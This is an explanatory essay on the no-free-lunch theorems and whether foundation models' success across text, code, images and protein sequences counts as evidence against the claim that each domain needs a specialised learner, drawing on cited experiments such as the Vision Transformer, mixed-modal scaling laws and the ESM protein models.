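# Cross-domain success of foundation models as evidence on the no-free-lunch theorems

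## What the no-free-lunch theorems say and what evidence could test

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about machine learning and optimisation, most of them from the 1990s. The best known concerns learning from examples. If every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases outside their training data, and that average is no better than guessing.

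Many people draw the practical lesson from this that each kind of problem, such as images, text or proteins, needs its own tailored learner (the specialisation claim). Much of machine learning has since moved the other way. Foundation models are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Most of them share one basic design, which engineers now apply to text, code, images, protein sequences and games. Whether this success counts against the theorems, the specialisation claim or neither depends on exactly what the mathematicians proved and on what kind of success it is.

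### The averaged theorem

Each input in a finite set has a true label of 0 or 1. A labelling assigns 0 or 1 to every input. A learner is any rule that takes some labelled examples, the training set, and returns a guess for every other input. Its score counts only inputs outside the training set, so memorising the examples does not raise it.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that for any two learners A and B there are, loosely speaking, as many labellings on which A makes fewer errors than B on unseen inputs as the reverse. The result holds when error is the number of mistakes, but not for every other way of scoring. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, had already published a version in which good performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal degree of bad performance in others.

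An example with three-bit inputs shows why. There are eight inputs, from 000 to 111, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to label them with 0s and 1s. Suppose a learner trains on 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100, with labels 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Eight of the 256 labellings agree with those examples, one for each way of labelling 101, 110 and 111. Here is how many of the three missing labels each of three learners would get right.

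| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Learner guessing 1, 1, 1 | Learner guessing 0, 0, 0 | Learner guessing 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Every column adds up to 12, so each learner averages 1.5 out of 3. Any other set of guesses would give the same total, because each guess is right in four of the eight rows. The five training examples don't favor any set of guesses, since all eight rows agree with them. Each column also has one 3, three 2s, three 1s and one 0. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, find the same pattern in a small example about predicting whether the morning's oatmeal will be tasty.

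Now suppose the world produces only constant labellings (all 0 or all 1) and labellings that copy a single bit or its negation. That leaves eight of the 256 labellings. The first four examples eliminate all of them except "always 0" and "copy the first bit", and the fifth eliminates "always 0". A learner that considers only these eight answers 1 for each of the remaining three inputs and gets all three right.

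Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction over another when both fit the data. The single-bit learner has a strong inductive bias, which helps in the orderly world but gives no advantage on average across the whole table. If 100 is the only input with label 1, the learner gets 0 of 3 right.

A bias also depends on how someone chose to encode the inputs. The textbook section *Limitations* recodes three bits x, y, z as a, b, c, where a is 1 when an odd number of the original bits are 1, b is 1 when x and y differ, and c is 1 when y and z differ. The recoding loses no information, but "copy x" becomes "check whether a and c differ". A learner that considers only constants and single bits among a, b and c therefore finds no rule that fits the five examples.

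The theorem also applies to procedures for choosing between learning methods. The standard one, cross-validation, holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the method that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that makes the most. Wolpert showed that the two procedures perform equally well on average over all possible labellings. Hardly any scientist would use anti-cross-validation, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, takes this as a sign that scientists share some assumption about the world that nobody has yet formalized.

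### The worst-case version

*The Bias-Complexity Tradeoff*, a chapter of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's (2014) textbook on machine learning theory, states a theorem about individual tasks rather than an average over problems. For any learner and any training set size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task on which the learner has, with probability at least 1/7, an error rate of at least 1/8, even though some rule labels every input of that task correctly. Another learner would succeed on the same task, a trivial example being one that always outputs the correct rule, whatever data it receives.

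The proof uses the same reasoning as the table. Let m be the number of training examples, and consider all 2^(2m) labellings of a set of 2m inputs. For any input the learner has not seen, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. The learner gets the same training data from both, so it makes the same guess and is wrong for exactly one. Its average error on unseen inputs is therefore 1/2. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its average error overall is at least 1/4, and its expected error must be at least 1/4 for some labelling. A short probability argument then converts this bound into the 1/8 and 1/7 of the theorem.

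Those figures get worse as the number of inputs per example grows. With k inputs for every example, the expected error on the worst task is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), which is 49.5% when k is 100. The theorem's truth is not in dispute, and Hirata (2025) formalised it for computer checking in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

The theorem establishes that every learner has some task on which it performs badly, and that this task differs from learner to learner. The proof fixes the learner first, then chooses a labelling on which that learner fails. It does not show whether anyone encounters such a task in practice.

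*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a version for optimisation. Any two search methods perform identically on average across all possible cost functions, counting only the distinct points each method tries.

### The assumption behind the average

Critics objected to the averaging almost immediately. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted that Schaffer's law is true but argued that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe, because it adds up performance over all labellings without regard to how probable each one is. In such a universe, no learner could learn anything from data, so all learners would perform equally well.

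Wolpert's later account concedes some of this. He writes that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving things, and that the theorems do not imply that it describes the world. In his account, a learner's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. But he adds, and critics tend to skip this point, that evidence against a uniform world does not by itself favour any particular learner. This seems right, and the three-bit case supports it. A world containing only parity rules ("label 1 if an odd number of bits are 1") would be just as orderly as a world of single-bit rules, but the single-bit learner would do badly in it.

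The harder dispute is over the burden of justification. In 1996 Wolpert placed it on anyone who prefers one learner to another, and he argued that the uniform case is in a sense typical because averaging over all possible distributions of problems produces it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument makes the same unsupported assumption again, this time about distributions of problems, and that Wolpert owes the justification. They keep a weaker statement that needs no averaging: no learner that works from data alone performs well everywhere that some other such learner does. This shows that every such learner needs an inductive bias, but it leaves open whether some biases are better than others for the problems people actually have. They also quote Wolpert's 1996 paper, where he denies claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice.

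### Most labellings have no short description

One way to measure how strange the uniform assumption is starts with writing a labelling's values in order as a string of bits. The labelling that copies the first bit of each input gives 00001111 for three-bit inputs. For 20-bit inputs, its string is 1,048,576 bits long, but a one-line program can still print it.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs a given string. A string with low complexity has some pattern that a program can use to generate it. A string with no such pattern has a complexity close to its own length, because even the shortest program that outputs it must contain nearly the whole string.

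Counting proves that patterned strings are extremely rare. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Programs are also bit strings, and fewer than 2^(n−k+1) of them have length n−k or less. Each program outputs at most one string, so at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all n-bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than themselves. For k = 20, that limit is 1 in 524,288, whether the strings are a hundred bits long or a billion.

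In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use this bound to reinterpret the averaged theorem. A labelling drawn uniformly at random is almost certainly one that no program can compress, so the examples carry no information about the remaining labels. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are mostly far simpler.

A string's complexity depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the complexity by a bounded amount, but for strings as short as eight bits, that amount can outweigh the differences between them. There is also no general procedure for computing complexity. Compressing a string proves that its complexity is low, but failing to compress it doesn't prove that its complexity is high, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found.

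### Some vocabulary for foundation models

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on examples. The architecture is the formula's structure, which engineers set before training starts.

A token is the unit in which a network takes in data. In text it is a word or part of one. In other domains it may be a small square of an image, one amino acid of a protein or one move in a game. The people who choose how to divide the data into tokens can build a good deal of domain knowledge into a supposedly generic system.

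The transformer, an architecture from 2017, passes a sequence of tokens through a stack of similar layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each list by mixing in numbers from other tokens, in proportions computed from the tokens themselves. The layer then puts each list separately through a small ordinary network. The design has no built-in grammar or two-dimensional picture structure, and even the order of the tokens usually has to be supplied as extra information. By contrast, a convolutional network, the older standard for images, slides small filters across the picture, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

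In next-token prediction, the network receives the start of a sequence and outputs a probability for each token that might follow. Training raises the probability of the token that did follow. The data need no human labeling because each sequence already contains the correct next tokens.

Pretraining is a first, usually long stage of training on a large, general body of data. The prediction task in this stage is called the pretraining objective. For example, the network may be trained to predict the next token or to fill in hidden tokens.

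Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task, adjusting all of its weights or a chosen subset. The alternative, training from scratch, starts from random weights.

### What experiments can and cannot refute

No experiment can refute the no-free-lunch theorem. Even if a single network did very well on every dataset ever collected, those datasets would be a tiny share of all possible ones, and the network would have to do correspondingly badly on the rest. The single-bit learner, for example, gets 3 of 3 in its own orderly world, but its average over the full table is still 1.5.

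*No Free Lunch Theorem (NFL)*, an introductory text for data scientists, presents a typical form of the specialisation claim, which is that no one algorithm serves all problems, so practitioners need a range of algorithms and the experience to choose among them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David similarly conclude their chapter by writing that every learner "has to be specified to some task". Some writers go further and use the theorem to argue against the possibility of general AI. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) objects to citing the theorem in these ways. It argues that Wolpert's result supports only the conclusion that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions.

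The blog post's logic is correct. The theorem implies that a learner must have some bias, but not that text and proteins need different biases. A single bias might suit most of the problems people care about if those problems resemble each other in the right way. Otherwise, each may need its own. Experiments can investigate which of these is true.

Cross-domain results can test the specialisation claim only if it is stated more precisely than usual. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single learner. A program that runs every available algorithm and uses cross-validation to keep the best one is itself a learner in Wolpert's sense, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that such automatic selection loses little accuracy. If that program counts as one learner, the specialisation claim is false almost by definition. The claim is more interesting if it is restricted to learners without separate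 parts for separate domains.

Tailoring by hand raises a related difficulty. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that many standard algorithms take both data and a model (a set of candidate rules) that the user supplies. The algorithm can be general while the user puts in a different bias each time. Researchers who report using one architecture for five domains should therefore list everything they changed between domains, including how they split the data into tokens.

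The standard of success also depends on how strong the claim is. On a strong reading, a general design will fail, or lag far behind, in domains that its inventors did not have in mind, so respectable results in a new domain are enough to weaken the claim. On a weaker reading, a tailored learner always has some advantage. Only a comparison with the best specialised method, using similar data and computing power, can test this.

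### Reusing designs, sharing weights and moving weights

Reports of cross-domain success tend to group together different kinds of experiment. The most common is architecture reuse, in which engineers train the same network design afresh in each domain, so the resulting networks share no weights. Success here counts against the strong reading, since it shows that the design's built-in bias is broad enough for several domains. A flexible design and plenty of data can't fully explain that success, because even a black-and-white picture of only 100 pixels has about 10^30 possible versions, and any realistic training set omits nearly all of them. Architecture reuse doesn't show whether the networks learn anything similar in the different domains.

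Joint training means training one set of weights on data from several domains at once. A large network may store unrelated solutions to these domains side by side, so its success may be no stronger evidence than architecture reuse. A more informative test compares the joint network with networks of the same design that each train on only one domain. If the joint network does better, data from one domain have helped in another. If training on one domain makes it worse in another, the effect is called negative transfer. We would expect this if the specialisation claim were true, but it can also happen because the network is too small for the combined load.

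In weight transfer, engineers take weights trained in one domain and use them to improve performance or speed up learning in another. The baseline is the same architecture trained from scratch on the same data from the new domain. This kind of evidence bears most directly on shared structure, because pretrained weights act as an inductive bias that the network acquired from data. For example, a three-bit learner might have trained on a hundred earlier tasks, all of which required copying a single bit, before it gets the five examples described earlier. That training helps only if the new task was generated in a similar way. If the new labels were uniformly random, the theorem would apply to the pretrained learner as it does to any other, and pretraining would give it no advantage on average.

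A gain over training from scratch still has several possible explanations. Pretrained weights may have sizes that make further training easier, which can be tested by starting from random weights with matching statistics. The old domain may contain pieces of the new one, as web text contains a lot of computer code. The baseline may have had too little training. Pretraining may also speed up learning without improving final accuracy, since a network trained from scratch often catches up when it has plenty of data.

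A failure of weight transfer is weaker evidence for the specialisation claim than it may seem. Weights trained on text could be useless for another kind of data even if the same architecture, trained from scratch on each, handled both well. The domains would then differ in the content a network has to learn, but one general design would still be enough to learn it.

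## Text, code and images handled by one model

The transformer was designed for machine translation, and in its first years engineers used it mainly for text. Images were an early test of whether it would work elsewhere. Convolutional networks had led image recognition for most of a decade, and their sliding filters build in the sort of assumption that, according to the specialisation claim, a learner needs for images.

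### Turning an image into tokens

Attention compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. With one token per pixel, each attention step would need about 2.5 billion comparisons. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, used larger pieces instead. Their network, the Vision Transformer, can process such an image in these steps:

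1. Cut the image into a 14 × 14 grid of square patches, each 16 pixels wide. This gives 196 patches.
2. Write each patch as a list of 768 numbers, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels.
3. Multiply every list by the same matrix of learned weights. The result is one token per patch.
4. Put an extra token, whose content is also learned, at the front of the sequence.
5. Add to each token a learned list of numbers that stands for its place in the sequence.
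6. Pass the 197 tokens through a standard transformer.
7. Feed the final state of the extra token to a small classifier, which gives a probability for each category of image.

Each attention step now needs fewer than 40,000 comparisons. Apart from cutting the image into patches, very little of the method is specific to pictures. Before training, the position numbers carry no information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position numbers, and the numbers showed the grid's rows and columns. In the lowest layers, some attention stayed close to each patch, much as a convolutional filter does, while some ranged over the whole image. So the network had learned from data part of what engineers build into convolutional networks.

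### Small and large training sets

That learning takes a lot of images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their networks to classify labelled pictures from three collections, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet, a standard benchmark. With the smallest collection (1.3 million images), the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, and its "Large" version did worse than its "Base" version. With 14 million images, the two versions performed about equally. The larger networks showed their full advantage only with 303 million. The best one scored 88.55% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large ResNet pretrained on the same data, and used about a quarter of the computing time.

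The three collections differ in content as well as size, so a second experiment gives better evidence of the effect of size. The team trained models on random subsets of the largest collection and kept the training settings fixed. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million. The team also built hybrids that fed the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. These had a slight advantage when compute was limited, but it disappeared with more compute.

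Dosovitskiy and colleagues sum this up as "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Every learner needs some inductive bias, so this is too strong if it means that bias became unnecessary. The extra data replaced only the bias specific to images. The weaker reading of the specialisation claim, that a tailored learner always has some advantage, holds here with 9 million training images but fails with 90 million.

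### Convolutional networks at the same scale

A weakness of the comparison was the age of the ResNets, which date from 2015 and 2016. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented an updated, purely convolutional network that competed well with the leading vision transformers of the time. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues then pretrained NFNets, an existing family of convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images without changing the architecture. The table compares their largest network with published results for vision transformers and includes Smith and colleagues' estimates of the compute used.

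| Network | Type | Pretraining cost (TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

This comparison is rough because the transformers trained on a slightly smaller version of the image collection and the NFNets were designed to run fast on this chip. Still, it shows no sign of the transformers' two- to fourfold saving in compute that Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured against ResNets.

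Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and trains stably. They base this on two designs that engineers had already selected over years, so their evidence doesn't show that almost any design would do. It does suggest that the success with images is due more to scale than to anything special about transformers. The tailored design also has no clear lead at this scale. Smith and colleagues grant the transformer only the practical advantage that engineers can use similar components for several kinds of data.

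### A scaling law for mixed data

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already reported that transformers for images, video, mathematics and text improve with size and compute along curves of the same form. Those results concern reusing an architecture for different kinds of data. Training one model on them together raises a further problem, because they may interfere with each other in the shared weights.

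Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, measured this competition in more than 250 training runs, with networks of 8 million to 30 billion weights. They used seven kinds of data: text, code, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules in a chemical notation. For one kind of data, they fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

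where L is the loss (a measure of prediction error), N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, at rates set by α and β.

The same design works for code and images, but these rates differ a good deal between the two. The fitted α is 0.37 for code and 0.13 for images, so using ten times as many weights cuts the middle term by 57% for code but by only 26% for images.

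For two kinds of data in equal parts, the predicted loss is the average of the two separate losses plus an interaction term:

−C + A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′

D is the total number of tokens of both types, and each pair of data types has its own constants. C is the maximum gain from information the two types share. The two positive terms measure the harm from competition between them. If C is larger than the sum of these terms, the joint network does better than the average of two separate networks, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call synergy. This test is demanding because one network with N weights must do better than the average of two networks with N weights each.

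For speech and text, the formula predicted that competition would give way to synergy at about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens. The team then trained a network with 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it did show synergy. This network was several times larger than those used for the fit, but the test covered only one of the seven pairs they studied. The claim that scale turns competition into synergy is also partly an assumption, because whenever C is above zero, the formula's competition terms must eventually fall below it.

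The competition was more directly visible during training. In one speech-and-text network with 2.7 billion weights, the error on speech stopped falling for roughly 15,000 steps, while the average error across speech and text kept falling smoothly. Larger networks had fewer such stalls, as one would expect if limited capacity caused them.

### Training on text and images from the start

Many systems that accept images began as language models to which engineers later added an image component. Natively multimodal models train on text and images from the beginning. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compared early fusion, in which the image goes more or less directly into the main network, with late fusion, in which it first passes through a separate vision network. When trained from scratch, the two performed about equally well, with early fusion slightly ahead at low computing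 budgets, so the separate vision network brought no clear benefit.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained single networks on both next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images, in which the network learns to remove random noise mixed into an image. Their larger runs combined 520 billion text tokens with 520 billion tokens of visual data, and they compared these with a baseline trained on the same text alone. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts text better. On ordinary web text, networks trained with unlabelled video matched the baseline or did slightly better. Networks trained with captioned images did slightly worse, and the team suspects the odd wording of the captions rather than the pictures. On a less familiar collection of notes, every mixture did slightly worse than the baseline.

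Images gained more than text did. In one test, Tong and colleagues trained a network on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. They trained other networks on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion of video, captioned images or plain text. All of these mixed networks beat the specialised one. This is one of the most direct counterexamples to the specialisation claim that joint training has produced, because replacing most of the task-specific data with other data improved the results.

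Other results from the same work support some specialisation. Giving text and images separate copies of the feed-forward network in each transformer layer lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and improved the generated images. Separate copies also add weights, so the gain may come partly from size. The best version used a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and learns which to apply to each token. Most of these experts came to process mainly text without being assigned to it. Image captioning and image generation used largely the same experts.

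As the computing budget grows, the ideal number of image tokens also rises faster than the ideal number of text tokens. The team estimates that going from 1 billion to 1 trillion weights makes the ideal ratio of image data to text data 51 times larger. A mixture of experts narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Most of these experiments were not entirely "from scratch", because the images first passed through SigLIP 2, a vision network that others had already trained on captioned pictures. A version that took in raw pixels predicted text just as well but generated worse images.

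In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers from Meta and the University of Oxford found the same asymmetry. They held the image data at 50 billion tokens and added as much as 200 billion tokens of text. Image understanding and image generation both improved steadily. The error fell even for images generated without a prompt, although Tong and colleagues had suggested that text helps generation because the benchmarks use written prompts.

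Shared knowledge about the world would explain that, and the researchers lean towards this view, but another of their experiments makes it less secure. When they replaced the real text with strings of repeated single letters, image generation improved more than it did with real text. Adding plain coloured rectangles to the text training data lowered text perplexity by 0.21 compared with training on text alone, while adding natural photographs raised it by 0.075 and adding video raised it by 0.052. Coloured rectangles have almost nothing in common with English prose, so some of the gains from joint training probably come from how the network trains and not from anything the domains share.

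The video result conflicts with that of Tong and colleagues, who found no harm. The disagreement may not mean much, because the effect is small, the two teams used different kinds of video, and the later team ran its experiments with a single random seed.

The same researchers tested whether a concept learned in one task carries over to another, using simple computer-drawn scenes. When they removed every yellow object from the image-generation data but left yellow in the questions and captions, for example, the network failed to draw yellow objects. Removing a colour or shape from the questions and captions instead made the network fail on questions about it. Knowledge of size, number and spatial relations carried over to some extent, mainly from understanding to generation. One set of weights can evidently hold two largely separate versions of the same concept.

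### Adding code to text

Code is closer to text than images are. Most developers of language models include it in pretraining, and many believe it improves reasoning in general. Comparing existing models can't settle this because they also differ in many other ways, so the best evidence comes from experiments that trained matched models on different mixtures of text and code.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0 to 100%. Scores on reasoning in ordinary language peaked at 25% code, where they were 3.4% higher in relative terms than with no code. Scores on factual knowledge fell by 3.4% at the same share and by 31% at 75% code.

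The abstract gives a larger gain in reasoning, 8.2%, from a network trained differently, first on half code and half text and then on a mixture that is 90% text. This network also gained about 4% in factual knowledge. However, the text-only baseline trained in one stage, so the second stage may account for part of the difference, which makes the 3.4% the cleaner estimate of what code contributes.

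*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) compares two ways of mixing code into the training data. In the competitive setting, code replaced text, as in the sweep above. In the additive setting, the researchers added code to a fixed amount of text, so a drop in performance could not be explained by the network seeing less text. They trained five networks with different random seeds for every mixture.

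Training on code helped with translating sentences into logical formulas and with arithmetic. In both settings, it hurt performance on turning active sentences into passive ones, on finding the shared meaning of word parts, and on general knowledge. Petty and colleagues found that the improvement on logical formulas came from putting the right words in the right roles, and that code made almost no difference to whether the brackets balanced. Across a wide set of multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, code made the results more spread out and raised the best ones, but the average change was not statistically significant.

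Later evidence is also mixed. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pools data from existing models, estimates that 15–25% code in pretraining is best for language tasks. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that more code was associated with higher scores on science questions and social reasoning but lower scores on physical reasoning, and that even scores on tests of the same skill could move in opposite directions. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) studied fine-tuning instead and found that code doesn't guarantee better reasoning, though code restricted to a suitable level of complexity usually worked better than a broad mixture.

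So positive transfer from code to text is modest and selective, and negative transfer also occurs. Code to text is a fairly easy case for transfer, because program files contain many comments in English, which Petty and colleagues did not remove.

### Whether one training objective is enough

Three other training objectives compete with next-token prediction, although a common summary of the last few years is that next-token prediction is enough for any kind of data. Masked prediction hides some tokens and trains the network to fill them in from the context on both sides. Contrastive training turns images and captions into lists of numbers and adjusts the weights so that matching pairs get similar lists and mismatched pairs get different ones. Diffusion trains the network to remove noise, as described above.

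The choice between the first two seems to matter little for text and speech. Aghajanyan and colleagues mostly used a hybrid that moves hidden passages to the end of the sequence, so that the network predicts them after seeing the text on both sides. When they repeated the speech and text runs with plain next-token prediction, the constants in their scaling law hardly changed.

The training objective matters more for images. The original Vision Transformer learned from human labels, not from any of these four objectives. In a small side experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained it to predict masked patches instead. It reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points better than training from scratch but 4 points worse than pretraining with labels. Tong and colleagues compared vision components trained in different ways. SigLIP 2, whose training is largely contrastive, led to better image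 understanding and better generated images than components trained to compress and reconstruct pictures. The components also differ in size and training data, so the objective may not fully explain the results. A fair comparison would train the same network on the same images with each of the four objectives, which none of these experiments did.

In practice, engineers combine training methods. The networks of Tong and colleagues use next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images, on top of a contrastively trained vision component. BAGEL, an open model from 2025, uses a similar combination. Commercial developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the network produces whole answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Meta did this for Llama 4 and Moonshot for Kimi K2.5, both of which take in text and images through early fusion. The experiments on joint training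 described here mostly stop before reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence of how much it contributes to a finished system's ability.

### What engineers still change for each domain

The largest differences are in how data are converted into tokens, which often requires a separate network. Aghajanyan and colleagues used these tokenization methods for their supposedly uniform model.

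| Data | Method of making tokens |
|---|---|
| Text and code | Frequent strings of characters, with numbers split into digits |
| Images | A separate network turns each image into 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192 |
| Speech | Another network produces 50 codes per second from a list of 2,000 |
| Molecules | A standard chemical notation writes each structure as a string |

The image tokeniser's training gave extra weight to faces and prominent objects. A transformer that receives such tokens has no image-specific parts, but its input reflects a good deal of knowledge about which images people care about.

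Position information varies less. The Vision Transformer numbers its patches in a single sequence, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw no significant gain from giving it two-dimensional coordinates. However, they had to stretch the position numbers across a larger grid when they fine-tuned on higher-resolution images. Tong and colleagues also let all patches of one image draw on each other, while a text token draws only on earlier tokens. They did this because a picture has no natural beginning or end.

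Image training also relies on augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture, such as cropped or mirrored ones. Smith and colleagues raised their best result from 90.3% to 90.4% by using several altered copies of each image during fine-tuning. Augmentation supplies a bias through the data. Engineers have to choose the alterations separately for each domain, because a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a sentence with its words reversed rarely means the same thing.

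## Protein sequences read as if they were text

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories have worked out far fewer shapes than sequences, so a method that infers shape from sequence alone would be very useful.

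A protein language model is a network trained on protein sequences as if they were text. Each amino acid is one token, so tokenization builds in much less domain knowledge than it does for images or speech. The training data also contain no English, unlike program files with their comments.

Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning* that evolution produces sequences very differently from the way people write text, and that methods for text might not carry over to proteins. Proteins are therefore a good test of the strong reading of the specialisation claim.

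### Why hidden amino acids reveal shape

Most protein language models learn by masked prediction, typically with 15% of the amino acids hidden. This can reveal something about a protein's shape because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolutionary time, which biologists call co-evolution. A mutation at one position can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. If every position varied independently, masked prediction would reveal nothing about shape.

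Suppose positions 12 and 57 lie far apart on the chain but touch once it folds. The amino acid lysine (K) has a positive charge and glutamate (E) has a negative one. Opposite charges attract and like charges repel, so the fold is stable with K at one position and E at the other. In an invented family of 100 related proteins, the counts might be as follows.

| | E at 57 | K at 57 |
|---|---|---|
| K at 12 | 45 | 5 |
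| E at 12 | 5 | 45 |

Position 12 is K in 50 of the proteins and E in the other 50. If training hides position 12, a network that ignores position 57 can only give each letter a probability of 50%. A network that uses position 57 can give K a probability of 90% when 57 is E, and 10% when 57 is K. Using position 57 lowers the network's perplexity, roughly the number of amino acids it is choosing between, from 2 to about 1.4. Training therefore strengthens the connection between the two positions. In a transformer, this connection can take the form of attention between positions, from which researchers can extract a rough list of contacts even though the training data contain no structures.

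Two positions can also vary together without touching, for example because both touch a third or because many members of the family inherited the same pair from one ancestor. Direct coupling analysis, a statistical method that predates protein language models, handles the problem of a shared third position by modelling all pairs of positions at once. It needs a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one related protein in each row and matching positions in the same column, and it fits a new model for every family. A protein language model instead uses one set of weights for all families and reads one sequence at a time.

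### The ESM models

ESM (Evolutionary Scale Modeling) is the longest-running line of protein language models. Rives and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, trained transformers on as many as 250 million sequences. Their main network, ESM-1b, has about 650 million weights.

To test whether ESM-1b had learned anything about protein shape, researchers fitted a simple linear formula to predict which positions touch from the network's internal numbers. They scored only the most confident predictions, for positions at least 24 apart on the chain, on proteins whose folds did not occur in the data used for the fit. ESM-1b's predictions were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 32.6% for direct coupling analysis and 8.4% for a transformer with random weights. So most of the information came from training, not the architecture.

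Specialised methods still did slightly better. A deep convolutional network trained to predict contacts from ESM-1b's internal representations reached 56.9% on one test set. The same kind of network reached 59.4% with inputs from RaptorX, a leading specialised system.

As with images, the transformer needed a lot of data. When trained on 0.1% of the sequences, a network with 670 million weights had a perplexity of 17.5, slightly worse than a simple method that counts short runs of letters. Perplexity fell to 11.0 with 10% of the data and to 8.5 with all of it.

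Choosing the data also took some biological knowledge. Public databases contain many near-copies of the same protein. Rives and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture, one on a collection full of close relatives and the other on a collection with one representative from each cluster of similar sequences. The first network's contact predictions were right 22.0% of the time, and the second's were right 35.3% of the time.

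Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, trained the next generation, ESM-2, in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion weights. Perplexity fell from 10.45 for the smallest to 6.37 for the largest, and improvements in structure prediction closely tracked this drop. Larger networks kept helping with proteins that had few relatives in the training data, but soon stopped helping with those that had many.

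*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025) describes ESM3, which no longer models sequence alone. Its developers also converted the arrangement of atoms around each amino acid into tokens and trained the network to predict hidden tokens of several types. The largest of its three sizes has 98 billion weights and was trained on 2.78 billion proteins, according to the paper's 2024 preview.

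The latest sequence model in the line, ESMC, is much smaller, with 6 billion weights in its largest version. The research institute Biohub released it in May 2026 after training it on about 2.8 billion sequences. The training compute listed in the model card, *ESMC 6B* (Biohub, 2026), is less than a quarter of ESM3's.

### AlphaFold as the specialised comparison

The best-known specialised system is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* outlines how its second version, AlphaFold2, predicts a structure:

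1. It searches databases for relatives of the protein and builds an alignment from them.
2. A first network module uses the alignment to form hypotheses about which amino acids are in contact.
3. A second module combines these into three-dimensional positions for the atoms.

AlphaFold2 also uses attention, but applies it along the rows and columns of the alignment. Its designers thus built in the assumption that comparing related proteins reveals structure. ESM-2 has no such component and has to store what it learns about each family in its weights. This probably helps explain its size. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* reports that ESM-2 has about 100 times as many weights as AlphaFold2.

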